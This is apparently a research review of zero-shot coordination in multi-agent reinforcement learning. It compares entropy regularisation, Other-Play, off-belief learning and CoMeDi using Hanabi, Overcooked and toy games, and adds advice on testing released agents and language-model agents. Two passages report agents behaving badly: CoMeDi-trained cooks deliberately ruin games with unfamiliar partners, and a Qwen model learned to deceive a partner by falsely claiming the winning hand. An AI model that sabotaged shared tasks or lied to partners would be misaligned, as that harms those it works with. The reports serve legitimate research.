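| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

At a coefficient of 0.01, the cross-play score had been 15.45 with two players and about 0.3 with four or five. With two players, closing the gap lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points. The method needs no extra computing per run, though finding the coefficient took a search.

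Each two-player result comes from only four runs, which could easily miss a less common convention. But a second set of four runs with the same settings also agreed, with a cross-play score of 24.48. Agents trained with different coefficients were also almost perfectly compatible, as long as both coefficients were high and close together. A common rival convention would probably have shown up in these tests.

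Earlier work in Overcooked had used coefficients between 0.005 and 0.1. Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play could keep improving as the coefficient rose to 0.5, and that self-play also improved in some kitchens.

Only the entropy coefficient changed, so these results suggest that the low-entropy runs disagreed because training amplified small early preferences. But higher entropy may also have taught agents to tolerate unfamiliar behaviour, since a fragile private code works poorly with a partner that often acts at random. Cross-play scores can't separate these explanations, but tables of how agents from different runs respond to each hint could. If the tables matched, the runs would have learned the same convention.

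### Games where high entropy fails

In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, two players earn 3 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. If all agents always choose the third action, every pair earns 2. Against a nearly random partner, the first two actions each earn about 1 and the third earns 0.67. Above the threshold, agents therefore rate the first two actions equally and the third lower. Two agents that each pick evenly between the first two actions earn 1.5 on average, less than the 2 they would earn by both choosing the third.

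In a real run the top two probabilities would never be exactly equal, so taking the most probable action would select one by chance and bring back the symmetry-breaking that the entropy had removed. The lever game has the same problem. Against a random partner the 0.9 lever is the worst choice, so high entropy leads each run to one of the other nine levers, and agents from separate runs earn an average of 0.11 when paired.

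The pet game fails for another reason. If Alice always spends 3 points to show Bob the pet, the team earns 7. The threshold, calculated as in the three-action game, is about 8.0. In the experiment, agents trained at 8.1 and above were fully symmetric. At 7.9 and below, Bob still guessed a pet when he received only a signal.

Forkel and colleagues then raised the penalty for showing the pet to 8 points. The best symmetric policy is still to show it, for a return of 2. But at a coefficient of 8, a Bob who sees the pet names it correctly only 71% of the time, declines 23% of the time and gets it wrong 6% of the time. Showing the pet is then worth 6.76 points before the penalty. A 3-point penalty would leave 3.76 points, more than the 1 point for ending the game, but an 8-point penalty leaves −1.24, so Alice ends the game. She would prefer to show the pet only at coefficients below about 4, where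 the free signals have already acquired private meanings. No coefficient gives the best symmetric policy, because that policy relies on Bob being almost certain to act correctly.

Yokai may have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The gap closed there only when agents could barely learn, and choosing the most probable action did not restore scores as it did in Hanabi and Overcooked.

### Other-Play and the symmetries it needs

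Other-Play leaves the amount of randomness alone and changes the partner. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's policy after relabelling. Self-play maximizes $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play maximizes the average over all the symmetries in a set $\Phi$:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right].$$

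Hu and colleagues implement this with a small change to ordinary training.

1. List the symmetries of the game. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a random relabelling for each agent separately.
3. Translate everything the agent observes and does through its own relabelling until the episode ends.
4. Update the policies with any standard algorithm.

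In Hanabi, giving one colour a private meaning then no longer raises the score. The objective also gives the right answer in the games where high entropy fails. In the game with payoffs of 3, 3 and 2, the first two actions each score 1.5 under relabelling and the third scores 2. In the pet game, private signals average 0 because they gain 10 points half the time and lose 10 the other half, while showing the pet scores 2 after an 8-point deduction.

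In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the original agents' average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The Other-Play agent, which had also trained on the auxiliary task, averaged 15.75 points with them, and the self-play agent averaged 9.15. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three. The sample is small, but the results suggest that conventions specific to one training run also hinder human partners.

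Relabelling adds little computation, but it requires knowing the game's symmetries. In Hanabi, these are obvious from the rules. In general, finding them is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, and no known algorithm solves that quickly in every case. Forkel and colleagues mention an algorithm that learns symmetries from the game, but the symmetries it finds are approximate and it may miss some.

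### Ties that relabelling leaves

Separate runs can disagree even when every symmetry is listed. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show this with a two-round lever game. In each round, the players choose between two identical levers. They gain 1 point if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other chose.

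Under Other-Play, the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either rule is optimal and has an expected return of 0.5. But a player who repeats fails to match a player who switches, so that pair averages −0.5. Relabelling cannot remove this tie, because "repeat" means the same thing whatever the levers are called. In the experiment, separate Other-Play runs learned the two rules about equally often.

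Hanabi seems to contain a similar tie. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that most Other-Play runs use hints about rank to mark playable cards, while one of the twelve original runs used hints about colour. Rearranging the colours can't turn one convention into the other. When the researchers trained an agent to prefer colour hints by rewarding it extra for them early in training, Other-Play agents averaged only 4.05 points with it. The extra reward also gave that agent some odd habits, so the difference in hints may not fully explain the low score. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, more than imperfect training, may account for the 8-point gap that remained in the original Other-Play experiment.

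Their remedy is to add a tie-breaking rule:

1. Train several policies with Other-Play.
2. Score each one with a function that everyone has agreed on in advance and that does not depend on labels.
3. Keep the policy with the highest score.

The function in their experiments is a neural network with random weights drawn from a shared seed. A preprocessing step replaces the labels in each game history with a record of when something first occurs and when it recurs, and the network turns the result into a number. A policy's score is the average of these numbers over the games it plays. If each run is equally likely to learn "repeat" or "switch", two teams with four candidates each would still end up with different rules about 12% of the time, when only one team has a candidate of the preferred kind. With eight candidates each, this falls below 1%. Each team has to train several policies but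 uses only one.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that the method is optimal if teams can agree on an algorithm but have no common labels. They still find it unsatisfactory, because teams that agree on a random scoring function have only replaced one arbitrary convention with another. A natural preference, such as favouring the simpler rule, might justify "repeat". But in another of their games, every Other-Play solution requires one particular player to change levers after a mismatch, and there is no reason to choose that player over the other. Treutlein and colleagues propose a stricter test of coordination between strangers, in which teams may share general ideas for an algorithm but no seeds, settings or code.

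### Off-belief learning

In self-play, a signal's meaning depends on when the partner sends it, and the partner chooses when to send it based on that meaning. This circular dependence allows many codes to be stable. Off-belief learning removes this dependence by having the agent assume, at each turn, that a fixed policy $\pi_0$ chose all past actions and that the policy being learned, $\pi_1$, will choose all future ones.

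If $\pi_0$ acts at random, a past action reveals nothing about what the partner knew. A hint that a card is green is still reliable, because the rules guarantee that it is true, but it doesn't show that the partner wants the card played. The agent can still plan ahead and give hints for their factual content, because it expects its partner to use those facts well.

For an agent with history $h$, the value of an action is

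$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B_{\pi_0}(h)}\left[\text{return after } a \text{, with } \pi_1 \text{ from then on}\right],$$

where $B_{\pi_0}(h)$ is the distribution of hidden states $x$, such as the agent's own cards, if $\pi_0$ had produced the history. The policy is a softmax of these values with a fixed temperature. Hu and colleagues prove that it is unique for a given $\pi_0$ and temperature. On the last turn, the values depend only on the rules and on $\pi_0$. On the turn before, they depend only on those and on the last turn's policy, and so on back to the start. At no point can a random early lean affect the answer.

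The proof requires players to take turns. If they act at the same time, as in the left-right game, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can reach either convention. Having the players decide in a fixed order, without seeing each other's choices, restores uniqueness, but the result may depend on the order and may be poor. In the lever game, the second player would assume that the first chose at random and therefore avoid the 0.9 lever.

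The table below compares what agents from separate runs should earn on average in the small games. The entries for off-belief learning assume a very low temperature and, in the first three games, a fixed order of play.

| Game | Best symmetric policy | High entropy | Other-Play | Off-belief learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs 2, 2 and a safe 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoffs 3, 3 and 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
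| Lever game | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Pet game, showing costs 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pet game, showing costs 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues train a separate network on games played by $\pi_0$ to predict a player's own cards. At each turn during training, the program samples a hand from this network, simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply as if the agent held that hand, and uses the result to update the agent. The finished level 1 policy then becomes the new $\pi_0$, and the process is repeated to train level 2. A level 2 agent can therefore infer things from its partner's actions, but only what follows from how level 1 agents play.

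They trained five runs per level with two players and ten with three, and also retrained Other-Play agents for comparison.

| Method | Two players, self-play | Two players, cross-play | Three players, self-play | Three players, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 22.71 | 22.50 |
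| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 23.19 | 22.85 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 |

Level 1 agents from separate runs are almost interchangeable, which supports the idea that inferences from partners' actions cause much of the disagreement between runs. With two players, the gap grows slightly at each level, from 0.07 points to 0.34. In theory the gap should stay at zero, but errors in the learned networks carry over from one level to the next.

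Level 1 agents, which use only the facts in a hint, score about 21 with two players. Forkel and colleagues' high-entropy agents scored 24.45 with partners from other runs, so they must also be drawing conclusions from each other's actions, and separate runs must largely agree on which conclusions to draw.

Forkel and colleagues also built their own version of off-belief learning on top of PPO. It scored 24.30 in two-player cross-play after six levels and 24.47 in three-player cross-play after four, close to the high-entropy scores. But a run took more than 240 hours, while a high-entropy run took more than 40 hours with two players and more than 60 with three.

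There is more evidence that off-belief learning works with human-like partners. Hu and colleagues trained an agent to imitate people, using about 241,000 two-player games from an online board game site. When paired with this agent, the level 4 agents averaged 16.76 points and the retrained Other-Play agents averaged 8.55. Forkel and colleagues tested their high-entropy agents only with other trained agents, so it is still unknown how well those agents would play with people.

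### When agreement is the wrong aim

Separate runs can agree because their agents all play equally badly. In one of Forkel and colleagues' two-player Hanabi settings, with a coefficient of 0.05 and updates that relied entirely on observed rewards, agents averaged 14.96 points in both self-play and cross-play. Agents trained with a slightly different setting scored almost 10 points more.

A high entropy coefficient can also push every run into the worse of two equilibria. In the worked stag hunt example, training with a small coefficient can settle at either of two points, one where both hunters mostly hunt the stag and one where they mostly hunt hares. Above a coefficient of about 0.28, only the hare point remains. All seeds then agree, but when both hunters take their most probable action, each gets 3 instead of the possible 4. Methods that enlarge the basin of a chosen equilibrium, such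 as Meta-MAPG's peer-aware updates, address this problem, but closing the gap between self-play and cross-play does not.

If agents will only play with their training partners, making separate runs agree has no benefit and may reduce their reward. In the pet game, agents earn 10 with a private code but at most 7 with a policy that works with strangers. In the left-right game, a symmetric policy earns at most 0.5 on average, though any pair that trains together can earn 1.

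Some researchers want separate runs to disagree. To train one agent that can adapt to many partners, they need training partners with a wide range of conventions, and ordinary seeds may not supply it. In the lever game, no number of self-play seeds would produce a partner that chooses the 0.9 lever. Sarkar and colleagues generate variety deliberately with a method called CoMeDi, which trains conventions one after another. The $n$th joint policy maximizes

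$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \beta \max_{k<n} J(\pi_n, \pi_k),$$

its self-play score minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for working well with the most compatible earlier convention. In the lever game, once earlier policies have taken the nine 1.0 levers, repeating one of them would score $1 - \beta$ and the 0.9 lever would score 0.9. With $\beta$ above 0.1, the tenth policy therefore takes the lever that ordinary seeds never choose.

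Measuring variety by score has an advantage over comparing actions, which would count the two Overcooked teams that differ only in their walking routes as separate conventions. The score-based method would give the second team a large penalty because it works well with the first.

The penalty also gives agents an incentive to sabotage games with unfamiliar partners. A cook can begin by putting a plate in an odd place, a signal that Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. Its training partner picks the plate up, but an unfamiliar partner leaves it there, and the cook then ruins the game on purpose. This lowers its cross-play score, even though it may make soup the same way as everyone else. Their solution, mixed-play, starts some training episodes with a stretch that mixes moves from self-play and cross-play, then switches to self-play at a random moment without telling the agents. After the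 switch, the agents earn reward for cooperating, so an agent that sabotages whenever the opening looks unfamiliar loses reward. An earlier method for Hanabi, ADVERSITY, prevents sabotage by reinterpreting what the agent has seen, much as off-belief learning does, but this works only in games with hidden information.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained one agent on all the conventions and tested it with people in Overcooked. This agent scored higher than agents based on plain self-play or on differences in actions, and participants rated it more favourably.

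## What training runs can say about the agent that is deployed

A developer may train many runs but release only one agent. Before training, the developer can estimate how likely the next run is to reach each convention, but this takes many runs. After training, the agent's convention is fixed unless someone changes its weights. The developer then needs to know how well the agent plays with the partners it will meet, which can be learned only by testing that agent.

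### Three conventions with unequal probabilities

Take a two-player game in which 60% of runs end in convention A, 30% in B and 10% in C. Two players score 10 if they follow the same convention and 0 if they don't. The probability that two independent runs match is

$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46,$$

so separately trained agents score 4.6 on average when they meet.

| Agent's convention | Share of runs | Score with its training partner | Average with agents from new runs | Score with partners who all follow A |
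|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 30% | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Over many seeds, the average score is 10 in self-play and 4.6 in cross-play. The self-play average correctly predicts every agent's score, but only with its training partner. The cross-play average is the right forecast for a pair of agents from two future runs, but no agent in the table averages 4.6 with partners from new runs. An average can even have the wrong sign for a particular agent. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs with the same reward had effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one measure of behaviour. Their mean is about +0.03, so anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect a positive effect from the second run.

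Suppose tests show that the released agent follows B. The right forecast for its play with partners from new runs is then 3, and the 60% chance that training would end in A matters only because it affects which convention those partners follow. In this simple game, three matches against partners known to follow A, B and C would identify the agent's convention, whereas a close estimate of the outcome distribution would take about 100 training runs.

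The agent's score also depends on the share $r_k$ of its future partners who follow convention $k$, which training runs may not reveal. An agent with convention $k$ will average $10\,r_k$. These shares match the outcome distribution only if the partners come from new runs of the same program. Sarkar and colleagues likewise define an agent's test score as its average return over the partners it meets at test time. They note that sampling such partners during training can require too many resources, for example when the partners are people.

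### Replacing half of a fleet

Now imagine a large fleet of identical agents, all copies from one run. Every pair scores 10. The operator retrains with a new seed and installs the new version in half the fleet. If agents meet at random, half of all meetings pair an old agent with a new one, and the expected average score is

$$10 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.46) = 7.3.$$

The fleet's average score stays at 10 if the two versions share a convention, which has a 46% probability, and drops to 5 if they don't. The 7.3 figure is the expected value over these two outcomes. If a mismatch scored −10 instead of 0, the average when the conventions differ would be 0 instead of 5. An operator who has identified the old version's convention can make a better forecast, because the chance that the new version matches is 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C.

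Developers often introduce a new version gradually to limit the damage if it is faulty. But if the old and new versions follow incompatible conventions, the gradual change itself causes failures. When a share $f$ of the fleet is new, a fraction $2f(1-f)$ of meetings are between old and new agents. This fraction peaks when half the fleet has been replaced and returns to zero when all of it has. The fleet average can also hide the problem early on. With 10% of the fleet replaced by an incompatible version, the average is still 8.2, but the new agents average only 1 because nine in ten of their partners are old. It is better to track each version's scores separately, and better still to pair the two versions in simulation before installing the new one.

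Retraining can start from the released agent's weights instead of new random ones. The agent will then probably keep its convention, just as most forks from a late checkpoint reach the same convention as the original run. A shared starting policy may also be why *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* found agreement across seeds. But changing the reward, the environment or the training partners could move the agent to another convention.

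Replacing the whole fleet at once prevents mismatches among its agents, but it does not help people or other companies' agents that have adapted to the old version.

### Choosing which run to release

In the example, every run scores 10 in self-play, so choosing the highest-scoring run doesn't improve compatibility. The choice is effectively random and produces an A agent 60% of the time.

Choosing which run to release can also favour a rare convention. Suppose that C yields 10.1 instead of 10 and that tests can detect the difference. A developer who keeps the best of ten runs will then release a C agent whenever at least one run reaches C, which has probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. That agent will fail with nine out of ten agents from new runs. The outcome distribution therefore describes new runs, and the developer's selection rule can make released agents very different from them.

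Choosing an agent by cross-play score favours whichever convention is most common among the test partners. With five runs to choose from, this method picks an A agent about 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a random pick. That is an improvement if the agent will meet partners from similar runs, but it makes a good choice less likely if the agent will meet people who all follow C.

The partner pool should therefore resemble the partners the agent will meet. In the test by Wolski and colleagues, agents trained with other seeds were good substitutes for agents from other implementations, but the test included no people and no agents trained by other methods.

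### A trial with people

In the Hanabi trial by Hu and colleagues, the 20 human players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The researchers had chosen both agents by their cross-play scores, but the self-play agent scored far lower with people than the 20.99 it had averaged with agents trained from other seeds.

The players knew Hanabi but were not experts, so some drop in score was to be expected. The researchers told them nothing about either agent and alternated which agent came first, so that practice would not favour one of them. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

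Because of those losses, the averages depend on the scoring rule. In this trial, a team that ran out of lives kept the points it had earned, but in many Hanabi experiments it would score zero. Under that stricter rule, the self-play agent could have averaged at most 3.75, because only 15% of its games would have counted and the maximum score is 25. The limit for the Other-Play agent would have been 13.75.

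The standard errors of the two averages, 1.23 and 1.18, reflect differences between games, including the players and the decks, but not differences between training runs, because the trial used only one agent from each method. The trial is good evidence that this Other-Play agent was a better partner for these players than this self-play agent, but much weaker evidence about the next agent that either method would produce. To compare the methods, researchers would need to test several agents from each with people, rather than run more games with the same two agents.

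### Human-like test partners

Trials with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so some researchers train networks to stand in for them. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces four of these human proxies for Hanabi, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. The networks were first trained to imitate moves from about 148,000 games on an online site, then improved by self-play with a penalty for moving away from the imitated style. Entrants in the challenge play 1,000 games with the proxies.

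These are some of the two-player results. A team that loses all its lives scores zero.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained to play with an imitation of human players | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Independent PPO, self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation of human players only | 2.12 | 0 |

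Even a single agent's average can combine good and poor scores. Other-Play's median was 19, so it scored at least 19 in half or more of its games. Its mean was only 13.91, so the other half must have averaged less than 9.

Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent to cooperate with a population of self-play agents. Here the population had 144 partners, with four checkpoints from each of 36 seeds. The agent still scored 7 points lower than the off-belief agent, which suggests that adding seeds doesn't necessarily add the conventions that people use. But this result comes from one Fictitious Co-Play run, and another might have scored higher or lower.

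The table ranks individual agents more reliably than it ranks methods. Dizdarević and colleagues trained independent PPO and Fictitious Co-Play with one seed each and used published weights for off-belief learning. For the methods that learn from human games, they trained three seeds and kept the one that best predicted human moves in validation games. Agents that predicted people's moves well did not always play well with people. The pure imitation agent was among the best at prediction but scored 2.12, while the agent trained to play with an imitation was among the worst at prediction but scored 19.41. Prediction may still help choose between seeds of one method, but the leaderboard gives no evidence that it does.

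The proxies also represent a particular group of people, because their training games came from players who follow the H-group conventions, a family of strategies popular on that site. Dizdarević and colleagues showed that the proxies resemble these players in several statistics but have not yet tested them in games with people. An agent could do well with the proxies but badly with beginners who don't know those conventions.

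An earlier experiment suggests that an agent's relative performance depends on who it plays with. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired two trained agents, and human experts with more than 500 hours of Hanabi experience each, with a range of unfamiliar players. Both agents outscored the experts overall. The agents tended to do better than the experts when playing with non-experts, but the experts did clearly better when playing with other experts. Each group played few games, so the pattern is uncertain, but it shows why an average over all human partners can be a poor predictor of results with a particular partner.

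### Language-model agents trained together

There is little evidence on how seeds affect language models that train together. In the most direct study, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents on three games where cooperation benefits both agents but each can gain by being greedy. In one of them, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide coins over ten rounds. In each round, the agents' private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which of them values each coin at 10 and which at 1. The agents exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to keep. They earn the most together if they reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more.

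Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with eight random seeds. With ordinary reinforcement learning, all eight runs ended in greedy play and scored 27.5 per round, a poor outcome like that of the stag hunt runs that all end with hares. They then used Advantage Alignment, which adjusts each update according to the partner's gains and the agent's own recent success. Six of the eight runs produced agents that cooperated most of the time, and two ended in greedy play.

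The average score with Advantage Alignment was 41.6 (standard deviation 8.5). If the two greedy seeds scored 27.5 each, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the overall average is not typical of either group.

The greedy seeds may be failed training runs rather than examples of a second stable outcome. Piche and colleagues report that in the weaker runs, the probabilities used to generate text drifted away from those used to compute the updates. The updates got worse, and the agents began to produce text that broke the required format. With the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three seeds broke down.

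Piche and colleagues also didn't test whether agents from different seeds work well together, because they paired each agent only with agents from its own seed. Agents from two cooperative runs might cooperate with each other, or they might differ in how they describe a hand or when they punish a greedy proposal. The Hanabi results can't settle this, because those networks start from separate random weights and learn their signals from scratch, while the Qwen agents all start from the same pretrained model and already share a language.

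There is more evidence on finished language models that play together without joint training. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave several models a version of the pet game in which showing the pet lowers the score by 5 points. In one test, a model wrote a program to play both roles, and the researchers treated each program as the counterpart of a training run. Across their small games, programs written separately by the same model scored lower when paired with each other than when each played both roles. So sampling from one fixed model can produce incompatible policies, although this doesn't show what changing the training seed would do.

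Results on other tasks are more favourable. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that Hanabi teams mixing a stronger and a weaker language model score higher than teams of only the weaker model and lower than teams of only the stronger one. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of one model beat a game-theoretic baseline in most two-player games without communicating, but were far less reliable in larger teams. Neither study tested models that had learned together.

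### Checks before and after release

A developer can identify the released agent's convention by pairing the agent with one reference agent for each known convention, in every role. The developer can choose the reference agents by clustering the cross-play matrix, as in *ConventionPlay*. If the released agent does well with its training partner and badly with every reference agent, it probably follows a convention that earlier runs did not reach. The test should use the exact checkpoint and settings that the developer will deploy.

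The next check is to test the agent with partners that played no part in training or selecting it. Testing with the same partners used for selection tends to make the winning score too high. Dizdarević and colleagues guard against this by keeping their proxies private and allowing each registered entrant only one set of 1,000 games. Developers should report scores separately for each group of partners, such as beginners, experts and other companies' agents, because a good average can hide complete failure with one group.

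After every retraining, the developer should test the old and new versions together in both seatings. If they are incompatible, the developer can train more seeds until one matches. In the three-convention example, this takes an average of 1.7 runs if the old version follows A and ten if it follows C. For C, continuing training from the old weights would probably take less compute.

A new language model version or a reworded prompt calls for the same test. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 chose to show the pet in about 75% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol far less often. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy cut its rate to about 5%, although the payoffs were the same.

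An agent's results can also get worse when only its partners change. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against a fixed copy of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit the larger model, sometimes by falsely claiming to have the winning hand. Models trained in the same way against fixed Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate instead.

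A developer can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of reference partners and testing the deployed agent with them at regular intervals. If the agent's scores fall with live partners but not with the reference partners, the live partners have probably changed. If both sets of scores fall, the developer should look for a change in the agent, its settings or the environment.
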